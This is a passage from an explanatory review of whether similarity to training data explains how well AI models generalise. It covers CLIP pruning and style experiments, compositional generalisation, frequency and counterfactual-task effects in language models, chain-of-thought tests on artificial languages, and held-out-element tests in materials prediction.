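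2. Remove every web image that is more similar to the sketch than that.
3. Add ImageNet's training images to the remaining web images, so that each sketch's nearest neighbour is equally close in both datasets.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on the result.

For example, if the ImageNet image closest to a drawing of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it, a web image with a similarity of 0.7 is removed. A web image at 0.55 is kept unless it is too similar to another sketch. The team repeated the procedure for other test sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

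| Similarity gap matched on | Images removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full web data) | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the 8.3 million training images closest to the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on sketches, based on the line relating the two accuracies for such models. The retrained CLIP scored 30 points above that line, a gap called effective robustness, although its nearest training images were no closer to the sketches than ImageNet's. The full model scored about 36 points above the line, so the closest images accounted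 for only around 15% of its advantage.

This result is strong evidence against explaining CLIP's success by the distance to the nearest training image. It is weaker evidence against similarity in general, because the pruning matches the web data to ImageNet only on the closest image to each sketch. After pruning, the web data still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a sketch was more than 90% of the cut-off, while ImageNet had 131,000. The pruned web data would therefore be much more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is on a measure that counted all fairly close images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect that these images strongly influenced CLIP's accuracy.

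They also point out that sketches of other objects stayed in the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed close matches to it, but CLIP could still learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. They didn't try to remove all sketches, because they saw no clear way to decide what counts as one. A tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed mug might or might not count.

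### Removing whole styles

Several of the same researchers attempted this a year later (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They distinguished sample contamination, where the training data contain near copies of test images, from domain contamination, where they contain other images in the same style. They labelled 19,000 web images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine texture was visible, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. The web data that the earlier study had pruned for all six test sets still contained at least 11 million renditions.

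With strict settings, the classifiers picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The team then trained CLIP on datasets of 57 million images with different mixtures of the two. They also cleaned the test sets, because some contained images in the wrong style. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the cleaned sets.

| Training data | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
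|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions and slightly more accurate on natural images. Dataset size and the removal of ambiguous images don't explain the drop, because the dataset in the second row is the same size and also leaves out those images, yet including renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy. The ratio between the natural-only model and the random-web model stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs alone is unlikely to close the gap.

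Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that this result "directly challenges" the earlier one. It does overturn the most optimistic reading of the pruning experiment, that the variety of CLIP's training data had taught it to recognise objects in unfamiliar styles. Sketches were not an unfamiliar style, because the pruned data still contained many drawings. But the result doesn't overturn the narrower finding that CLIP could lose the images closest to each sketch and keep most of its accuracy. Together, the experiments show that CLIP needs some experience of a style but doesn't need a close match for each test image.

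Natural images also helped models learn about renditions. When the team added renditions to natural datasets of different sizes, models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on the rendition tests. How much a given number of renditions helps therefore depends on what else the model has learned.

Some tests use styles that hardly occur on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions, such as covering a photograph with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. Measured by the statistics of their CLIP embeddings, these images were at a distance of about 70 from the web data, compared with 40 for older tests that used blur and noise. One large model, first trained with CLIP, scored 88.2% on images with a checkerboard of bright and dark squares, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on images with stickers.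 Guessing among the 16 classes would give about 6%.

The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of these distortions, so a lack of similar training images doesn't always lead to failure. A single distance for the whole collection can't explain why the same model did so much better on one distortion than another. Li and colleagues cite the models' low accuracy as further evidence that their images are OOD. That may be a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it assumes that less familiar images are harder, so the low accuracy can't also be evidence for the similarity hypothesis.

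### The alignment hypothesis

Developers often fine-tune CLIP on several styles of image and then use it on another. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied what predicts success in this setting in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They grouped test images from five standard datasets by their similarity to the nearest image in LAION-400M, and found that this similarity was only weakly related to accuracy after fine-tuning.

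A different score, called alignment, worked much better. It is the cosine similarity, measured before fine-tuning, between the embedding of an image and the embedding of its correct label, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Accuracy after fine-tuning was almost zero for some of the least aligned images and close to perfect for the most aligned. The alignment hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model will do well on an image if and only if the pretrained model placed that image near its correct label.

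Nearest-neighbour similarity can fail as a predictor because a web image that looks almost the same as a test image is of little use if its caption doesn't mention the object, or if CLIP never learned to connect the image with its caption. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the difference both to whether similar data existed and to how well the model learned it.

However, alignment is very close to a measure of whether CLIP already gets the answer right. If an image of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 to every other label, CLIP will answer "dog" without any fine-tuning. If the similarity to the dog label drops to 0.20 and the others stay the same, CLIP will be wrong. Alignment isn't identical to accuracy, because it doesn't include the similarities to the other labels, but using it still largely means predicting a model's later performance from its earlier performance.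 Calculating it also requires the correct label for each test image, which someone forecasting accuracy on new data doesn't have.

Some of the relationship is also due to errors in the datasets. Many of the images with the lowest alignment had the wrong label, so a model that recognised them correctly was marked wrong. The team discarded images with alignment scores below 0.15, which removed 12.4% of one dataset and 7.6% of another, and images with scores above 0.4, which often had the name of the object written in the picture. They divided the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise sharply. All the fine-tuning methods they tested did poorly on the less aligned images, and recent methods did no better there than a combination of older ones. So mislabelling explains only part of the problem, and fine-tuning mostly fails to teach the model what it didn't learn in pretraining.

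### New combinations of familiar styles and objects

If CLIP was trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, it may be able to recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned about sketches and about dogs. Success on new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. The pruning study did not determine whether compositional generalisation explains CLIP's accuracy.

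Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles. All the training sets included photographs of every class. Some also included four other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles. The researchers varied which sketches were in the training data and tested every model on sketches of the same held-out classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

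| Other training images | No sketches | Sketches of other classes in the test's list of answers | Sketches of classes outside that list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5 | 19.2 | 27.1 |
| Photographs and four other styles | 30.1 | 28.1 | 36.9 |

Adding other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy by about 9 to 11 points in every column. Adding sketches brought the training data closer to the test in style but slightly lowered accuracy in the middle column. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of certain classes, the model can come to treat the sketch style as evidence for those classes and choose them over the correct answer. Sketches of classes that weren't possible answers gave the benefit of a familiar style without this problem. The shortcut is the same kind of spurious correlation as the metal tokens in the X-rays,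 and it arose because the researchers added more similar data.

Accuracy reached 44.3% when the training data included sketches of the test classes. The best mixture without those sketches reached 36.9%, which is much closer to that figure than to the 19.5% from photographs alone. Kempf and colleagues propose that the pruned CLIP models also kept their accuracy because their training data had many styles and many sketches of other things to combine. They say more analysis is needed to exclude other causes, and their own models were far smaller than those in the pruning study.

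Recombination failed badly for the doodles. One model correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but 1.7% from classes it had seen only in other styles. Removing the style names from the captions didn't help. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer features and neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. The researchers conclude that the network had learned to process doodles largely separately, so what it had learned about dogs from photographs didn't help it recognise doodles of dogs. Counting how many parts of an image were familiar would not have predicted this failure, because both the style and the classes had appeared in training.

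### How many combinations a model needs

Researchers can control every combination of properties in simple artificial images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of an image, such as the colour and shape of an object, but withheld some pairs of values. When each property had three values and each value was shown with two of its three possible partners, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairs. For coloured digits, accuracy was about 78 points lower on new pairs.

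Using four times as many training images of the same pairs still left drops of 60 to 80 points. But in that test each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can't learn whether a label refers to the colour or the shape, however many images it is trained on. The result therefore shows that more images can't make up for a lack of variety, which matters for web data with many near-identical images. It doesn't show that more images are useless when the data are varied.

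Training on more of the possible pairs did improve accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was at chance when training included less than about 10% of the pairs, 60% to 80% when it included between a quarter and three quarters, and above 90% on most datasets when it included more than three quarters. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test pairs.

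The networks that succeeded had embeddings in which the properties added up:

u(red square) = u(red) + u(square)

A network with this structure can work out a new combination by arithmetic. If it has seen a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, the embedding of a blue square must be

u(blue square) = u(blue circle) + u(red square) − u(red circle)

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that is right on all the others, if each combination's embedding is exactly the sum of the vectors for its separate values and those vectors are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, the classifier could learn from 20 pairs and get the other 80 right. Pretrained models, including CLIP, had this structure only in part. They did better than chance on new pairs but were far from perfect.

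CLIP looks much more capable in a study of everyday photographs. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected photographs whose combination of objects never occurred in a model's training data, although each object did. CLIP found the right photograph for a caption nearly as well with these combinations as with familiar ones. The researchers could also predict its success from how often each object had appeared in training, using the geometric mean of the counts. For two objects that appeared 100 and 10,000 times, the mean is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000. Adding 900 images of the rarer object would raise this mean as much as adding 90,000 of the more common one, because either addition makes that object ten times as common.

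This prediction is useful and needs only the training data, and it uses counts of the parts instead of the distance to the nearest example. The test is fairly easy, though. To find a photograph of a dog and a violin, CLIP only has to detect both objects, not how they relate. Some combinations may also be less new than they seem, because the researchers counted an object as present only if the caption named it. Many training images could show a dog and a violin but have captions that mention only the dog.

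These differences may explain much of the apparent conflict with the results on artificial images. On the web, most common objects appear alongside many others, a variety that the artificial datasets lacked. The task matters as well. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned CLIP was over 90% accurate on new pairs of colour and shape in pictures of a single object. ViLT, another model that combines images and text, often failed on the same task, for example calling a cyan cone blue.

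Network design also affects generalisation. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models for *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* and concluded that standard designs lack the inductive biases needed for new combinations. Their design, which builds in some separation between properties, improved accuracy by 23% over the baselines. Two models can therefore differ widely in how well they recombine what they have learned, even if they have the same training images and so the same distance to every test image.

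*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, for a model with standard training to recombine familiar properties successfully, as the paper defines success, its embeddings must be sums of separate parts, with different properties in perpendicular directions. CLIP and two other families of image model have this structure to some extent, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. Measuring it could help predict which models will cope with new combinations, but an evaluator first has to know which properties will be recombined.

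## Language models and the similarity of tasks to their training text

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, code and other writing, a stage called pretraining. Users then give it tasks in words. Under the similarity hypothesis, the model will do better on tasks whose text resembles its pretraining text. CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches when researchers retrained it without the closest training images, but retraining a large language model is expensive, so most of the evidence about text comes from comparing finished models with their training text.

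Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, directly tested the hypothesis that language models perform better on tasks that resemble their training text. They note that many researchers took this hypothesis for granted, and that earlier checks were mostly limited to looking for test items that overlapped with the training data.

### One task in seven languages

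Their first experiment varied only the text of a single task. They took 1,000 posts from two internet forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, and asked a model which forum each post came from. The model, Pythia-6.9B, has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They then machine-translated the posts into six other languages and measured the KL divergence between the token frequencies of each version and those of the Pile.

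The model did best in English, the version closest to the Pile. When the researchers translated a growing share of each post, performance tended to fall gradually. They saw a similar decline on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. So greater similarity goes with better performance when the difficulty of the task stays about the same. However, the similarity measure was too coarse to rank the six foreign languages against one another, and machine translation may have made some posts harder for any reader.

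They then used the same kind of post but asked the model to guess whether the author had posted before or after noon. The text was almost exactly as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy was at chance in every language, presumably because a post about bicycle gears contains very little information about the time of day. As with a concept shift, a measure computed from the inputs alone can't distinguish the two tasks.

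### Different tasks and six measures

People usually use the hypothesis to explain a model's results on different tasks, such as arithmetic and film trivia. For these, Yauney and colleagues used about 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied test suite that includes logic puzzles and guessing films from emoji. They added two models trained on C4, another web collection. One of them, Flan-T5 XL, had further training on more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions. The table gives the rank correlation between each similarity measure and performance when the prompt contained no worked examples.

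| Measure | Sign the hypothesis predicts | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of word pairs | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE (compares distributions of embeddings) | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Similarity to the nearest document | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mean similarity to the nearest 1,000 | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
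| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

There were 30 correlations, including those from runs with two worked examples. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of them would look significant by chance, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.17%, and none of the correlations was significant at that level.

This result does not rule out a relationship. With so few tasks, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.7 in size to be statistically significant, and the −0.67 for Flan-T5 XL came close and was in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But most of the other values are near zero and several have the wrong sign, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that similarity is the main reason a task is easy.

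Comparing questions within a task controls for differences in difficulty between tasks. In this comparison too, the questions that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to their nearest document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. The result was the same for a model fine-tuned on standard language tasks, whether the researchers measured distance to its pretraining text or to its fine-tuning examples.

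The measures also disagreed with one another. Tasks whose questions had close matches in C4 tended, if anything, to have lower MAUVE scores (a correlation of −0.48), although both measures are meant to rise with similarity. Whether a task counts as "similar to the training data" therefore depends on the measure used.

Yauney and colleagues say they haven't disproved the hypothesis. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and similarity might matter more in larger ones. All the tasks might also have been so close to the training text that the remaining differences were too small to matter. And if a model does badly on nearly every task, its results can't show what makes some tasks easier. *LMD3* (2024) argues that the right measure can explain a significant share of the variation in performance. Both papers could be correct, but a measure chosen because it fits known results counts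 as a predictor only if it also works on new tasks.

### Common numbers

How often particular words or numbers occur in the training text is a narrower kind of similarity, and it has predicted performance much better. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model also trained on the Pile, on multiplying pairs of numbers below 100. They also counted how often each number appeared in the Pile. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate on questions involving 24 than on questions involving 23, which is rarer.

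To summarise such differences, they defined a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 25.5% of the multiplications right, and the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers, counted individually, was 69 points. Counting how often both numbers appeared close together gave a gap of 84 points. For addition, accuracy was 80.6% and the gap for individual numbers was 29 points.

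Memorised sums don't seem to explain all of this. When the researchers removed the combinations that the model nearly always got right, which it had probably memorised, accuracy on the rest still depended strongly on frequency. The rarer numbers weren't new to the model either, since each appeared millions of times in its training text.

The paper makes no causal claim, and an obvious rival explanation is that the numbers people write most often tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. The gap also has to shrink as a task becomes easy, so a gap of zero on an easy task doesn't show that frequency has stopped mattering. For example, GPT-J-6B reached 99.6% accuracy with eight worked examples when converting decades to years, which only means adding a zero, and the gap was zero.

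### Common tasks and likely answers

With ciphers, researchers can vary how common a task is while keeping the procedure the same. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifting by 13 is no easier than shifting by 12, but it is over 100 times more common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used such pairs to test three predictions derived from the fact that language models learn by predicting text. Models should do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text, and when the input is likely text. These factors should not affect the accuracy of a program that simply follows the rule.

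These were GPT-4's scores in 2023:

| Task | What the researchers varied | Accuracy, high probability | Accuracy, low probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | The variant of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in a shift cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

The errors often looked like guesses at a plausible sentence. GPT-4 should have decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but it produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse. It decoded the same sentence perfectly when the shift was 13. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave a wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

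A year later, the same group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). They found that most of the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had gone. For example, the model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

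o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable text. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the researchers made the problems harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare version of a task. It used far more to form acronyms from second letters than to form ordinary ones.

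### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, extended the idea to 11 tasks. For each one, they changed an assumption that holds in most text but kept the method of solution. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine to carry and three left over. Other variants used a version of Python with list positions counted from one instead of zero, and a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

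A model could fail such a test only because it misread the instructions. To check for this, the researchers also asked simple questions about the changed rules, such as which number follows 8 in base 9 (the answer is 10). They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of 2023. On most tasks the models beat chance under the changed rules, so they had learned something that carried over, but they scored consistently and substantially lower than under the usual rules.

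The rule for adding in base 9 is rare in the training text, but a base-9 question is worded almost the same as an ordinary sum, so a measure based on wording would rate the two as about equally familiar. This may help explain why studies find such clear frequency effects when they count the feature that matters to the task, while general measures of textual similarity predict so little.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes the lower scores to models learning only from P(Y | T = 0, Z), where Z is the content of a question, Y is its answer, and T is 0 for the real world and 1 for the altered one. On this account, the training data cannot show models what happens when T is 1. This is an idealisation, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose variants that exist. Programmers use base 16, several programming languages count from one, and some chess players rearrange the pieces. Web text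 includes examples of all of these, but far fewer than of the standard versions.

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the published repeat of the cipher tests stops at o1. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) gave six more recent models a related test, with open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but all six were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, which tend to follow more stable mechanisms. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The test also grades long causal accounts, for which a perfect answer is harder to define, so it can't show whether current models still do worse at base-9 addition than at base-10. A repeat of the older tests would need problems hard enough to keep scores below 100%, as o1's results showed.

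### Chains of thought in an artificial language

Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that this works only on problems close to the training distribution. They trained their own models, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, from scratch on an artificial language, because people outside a company usually cannot check what its models were trained on.

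The language has strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter of the string to the end. A problem gives a string and two operations, and the model writes the intermediate result and then the answer. Rotating and then shifting APPL gives NCCY and then CCYN. On combinations from the training data, the models got every problem right. On new combinations they failed in an odd way:

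| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model performed the first operation correctly and then continued with the steps of a problem from its training data. Asked to rotate APPL twice, it would write NCCY and then shift it to get CCYN, whereas a second rotation would have given APPL. In the last two rows, it wrote the steps in the order used in training but still got the right answer, because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. When the researchers replaced rotation with reversing the string, where order does matter, the steps and the answers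 were both wrong every time.

Small changes in length had the same effect. Models trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger public models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the artificial language. Both were perfect on familiar problems but scored 8.52% and 0.01% respectively on new combinations. After training on two-step problems, they almost never solved problems with one or three steps.

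These results show that a model can write correct-looking steps without learning the operations as separate parts. Three of the four combinations contain enough information to work out the fourth, and a network whose embeddings added up as Uselis and colleagues described could have done so. Model size made little difference, which suggests that size alone can't make up for such narrow training data.

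The paper's broader conclusion, that chain-of-thought reasoning in general is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, goes well beyond its experiments. Some of the zero scores were unavoidable, because in the conditions that Zhao and colleagues call partly or fully out-of-distribution, at least one operation never appeared in training. Its name was an arbitrary symbol, so a person who had seen only "F2" in use could not know what "F1" meant either. Only the tests with new combinations of known operations, or with new lengths, test reasoning.

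The training data were also extremely uniform. A model trained only on four-letter strings gets no evidence that strings can have other lengths, while commercial models are trained on problems of many lengths and on thousands of subjects. The fine-tuned models had this broader training, but the symbols were unexplained, so they had little chance to use it, and their answers before fine-tuning were random. A fairer test of what they had already learned would describe the operations in plain English. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language may lack much of the richness of real text, and that nobody can measure the distance between a test and a commercial model's unknown training data.

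Adding new combinations at a rate of about 0.015% of the data was enough for the models to solve problems on which they had scored zero. If that is a share of all 456,976 four-letter strings, it comes to about 70 examples. The researchers take this as a sign that models need similar patterns in training.

The paper supports its argument with a bound on test error. For a loss between 0 and B, and n training examples, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

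test error ≤ training error + 2B × TV + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the test combinations never occur in training, TV is 1 and the bound on the error is at least 2B, even though the loss can't exceed B. The bound is therefore equally uninformative for shift–shift, where nearly every answer was wrong, and for shift–rotate, where every answer was right. According to a second theorem, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of new elements in a problem, but its proof assumes that each new element multiplies that chance by a fixed factor below one, which is nearly the conclusion.

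### Similarity of method

If models can use general methods, the documents that matter for a problem should be those that show how to solve that kind of problem, whatever numbers they contain. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such documents in a sample of 5 million from the pretraining data of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

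Retraining a model without each document in turn would be impossibly expensive, so the researchers estimated the effect with influence functions:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Here L is the model's loss on the document and f is the log-probability of the answer the model gave. ∇ describes how each changes with the model's parameters, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained model. The result estimates how much f would rise if the document had slightly more weight in training. In a smaller-scale check, the researchers removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random.

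The answers to 55% of the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Absence from the data doesn't fully explain these low figures, because a partial search found documents containing an intermediate step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and these documents had little influence.

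The influential documents tended to explain or apply a method. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, whatever the numbers, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. To check whether this was only because the mathematical questions looked alike, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Most of these showed no such pattern, though some of the shared influence seemed to come from how the steps were laid out.

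The study's main weakness is that it sampled only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. The method also involves many approximations, and the study ignores fine-tuning. It covers only mathematics that the models could do at least 80% of the time, so it doesn't show what the models rely on when a problem is hard. Ruis and colleagues call their findings evidence, not proof, and don't deny that models sometimes retrieve memorised answers.

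Training experiments also give some support. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms (procedural data), then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The procedural data shared no meaning with the later material, but training on it first improved later training in several domains. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular skills. Because the researchers chose the training data, these results are better evidence of cause than a correlation between finished models' performance and their training text.

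So similarity of method may be what matters for reasoning, which would fit the failure of word counts and embeddings to predict performance across BIG-bench Lite. Similarity of method is also harder to use for prediction, because while a program can count how often "24" appears in a trillion tokens, finding every document that demonstrates a method relevant to a new problem requires knowing which methods would solve it.

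### Training on a model's own attempts

All these comparisons assume a fixed body of training text. Reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train models to reason, removes that assumption. According to OpenAI, the o1 models learned in this way to produce a long chain of thought before answering. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the change as a move from only minimising prediction errors to maximising a reward. The two goals can be written as follows:

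Pretraining: minimise the average of −log p_θ(x), with x drawn from P

Reinforcement learning: maximise the average of r(q, a), with a drawn from p_θ(a | q)

In pretraining, the text x comes from a distribution P that does not depend on the model. In reinforcement learning, the model, with its current parameters θ, generates an answer a to a problem q, and r is the reward for that answer. Each update to θ therefore changes the data the model learns from next.

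If a model gets 10% of base-9 sums right and makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 sums, about 800 of the 8,000 attempts will be correct. Training makes attempts like those more likely. If accuracy rises to 30%, the next round will contain about 2,400 correct attempts. After several rounds, the model has practised on thousands of correct base-9 solutions, though hardly any of them occurred in its pretraining text and no person wrote them.

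It is no longer obvious what counts as in-distribution for this model. If the training distribution is the pretraining text, base-9 addition is still rare, and the model's success looks like generalisation to an unfamiliar task. If it also includes the model's own attempts, base-9 addition has become a familiar task. An advocate of the similarity hypothesis could choose the second definition after every success and the first after every failure, so that no result could count against the hypothesis. To make a prediction, they would have to fix the definition in advance and see the model's attempts, which companies rarely publish.

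Reinforcement learning should also weaken some frequency effects, because a correct answer earns the same reward for a shift of 12 as for a shift of 13, however rare shifts of 12 are online. But the model can learn only from the attempts it makes, which depend at first on its pretraining. If only correct answers are rewarded and all eight of its attempts at a sum are wrong, it learns nothing from that sum. This fits the mixed results for o1, which nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks but still did better when the answer was a likely sentence. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full account of a model has to consider every kind of optimisation that shaped it.

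It doesn't show how o1 improved, however. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, which may have included practice on ciphers and acronyms. If it did, o1's scores on the rare variants measure performance on familiar tasks. Otherwise, they are evidence that practice on some problems improves performance on others.

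## Predictions for new materials and molecules

It is easier to tell what is new to a model in chemistry than when a language model trains on its own attempts, because researchers can remove every compound of an element from the training data and then test the model on those compounds. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 such tests, each holding out an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry. The models did well in most tests and failed mainly on materials whose representations in the model were far from those of the training data.

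### Holding out an element

The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change per atom when a compound forms from its pure elements, which helps to show whether a crystal is stable. The data came from three databases of quantum-mechanical calculations. The models included ALIGNN, a graph neural network that processes atoms, bonds and bond angles, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many simple decision trees. One of the scores was

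R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true energy, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average energy in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

On randomly chosen materials from a database of 146,000, ALIGNN scored 0.996 and XGBoost 0.979. When one element was missing from training, ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests and XGBoost in 68%. When a space group, a fine-grained class of crystal symmetry, was held out instead, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time. Slightly stretching a cubic crystal changes its symmetry class but hardly moves its atoms, so a training set without cubic crystals can still contain structures almost identical to them.

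Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions, with R² below zero for hydrogen and fluorine. ALIGNN's predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies of oxygen compounds and 0.7 with those of hydrogen compounds, because much of the error was a consistent overestimate. For example, if three compounds have energies of −3, −2 and −1, and a model predicts −1, 0 and 1, the correlation is perfect but R² is −5. A chemist could use such a model to rank compounds, and could correct the bias with a few known energies.

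Li and colleagues found that the size of the training set explained little of the difference between elements. Chemical properties such as electronegativity didn't fully explain it either, since chlorine and sulphur are also electronegative but caused no trouble. They then trained a second model to correct the errors of the first, and checked which features the corrections used. For the three difficult elements, the corrections depended much more on composition than on structure. The researchers conclude that the relationship between chemistry and energy is very different for these elements, which resembles a concept shift.

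### Statistically and representationally OOD

Li and colleagues call test data statistically OOD if the distribution of some attribute differs from the training data, which is true of all their tests. Data are representationally OOD if they also lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation. To measure this, they did the following:

1. Represent each material by its embedding, or by a list of calculated properties for the tree models.
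2. Compress these vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Place a small bell curve on every training point and add the curves up, which gives the density of training data around each test point.
4. Count a test point as outside the training region if the density there is below 0.001.

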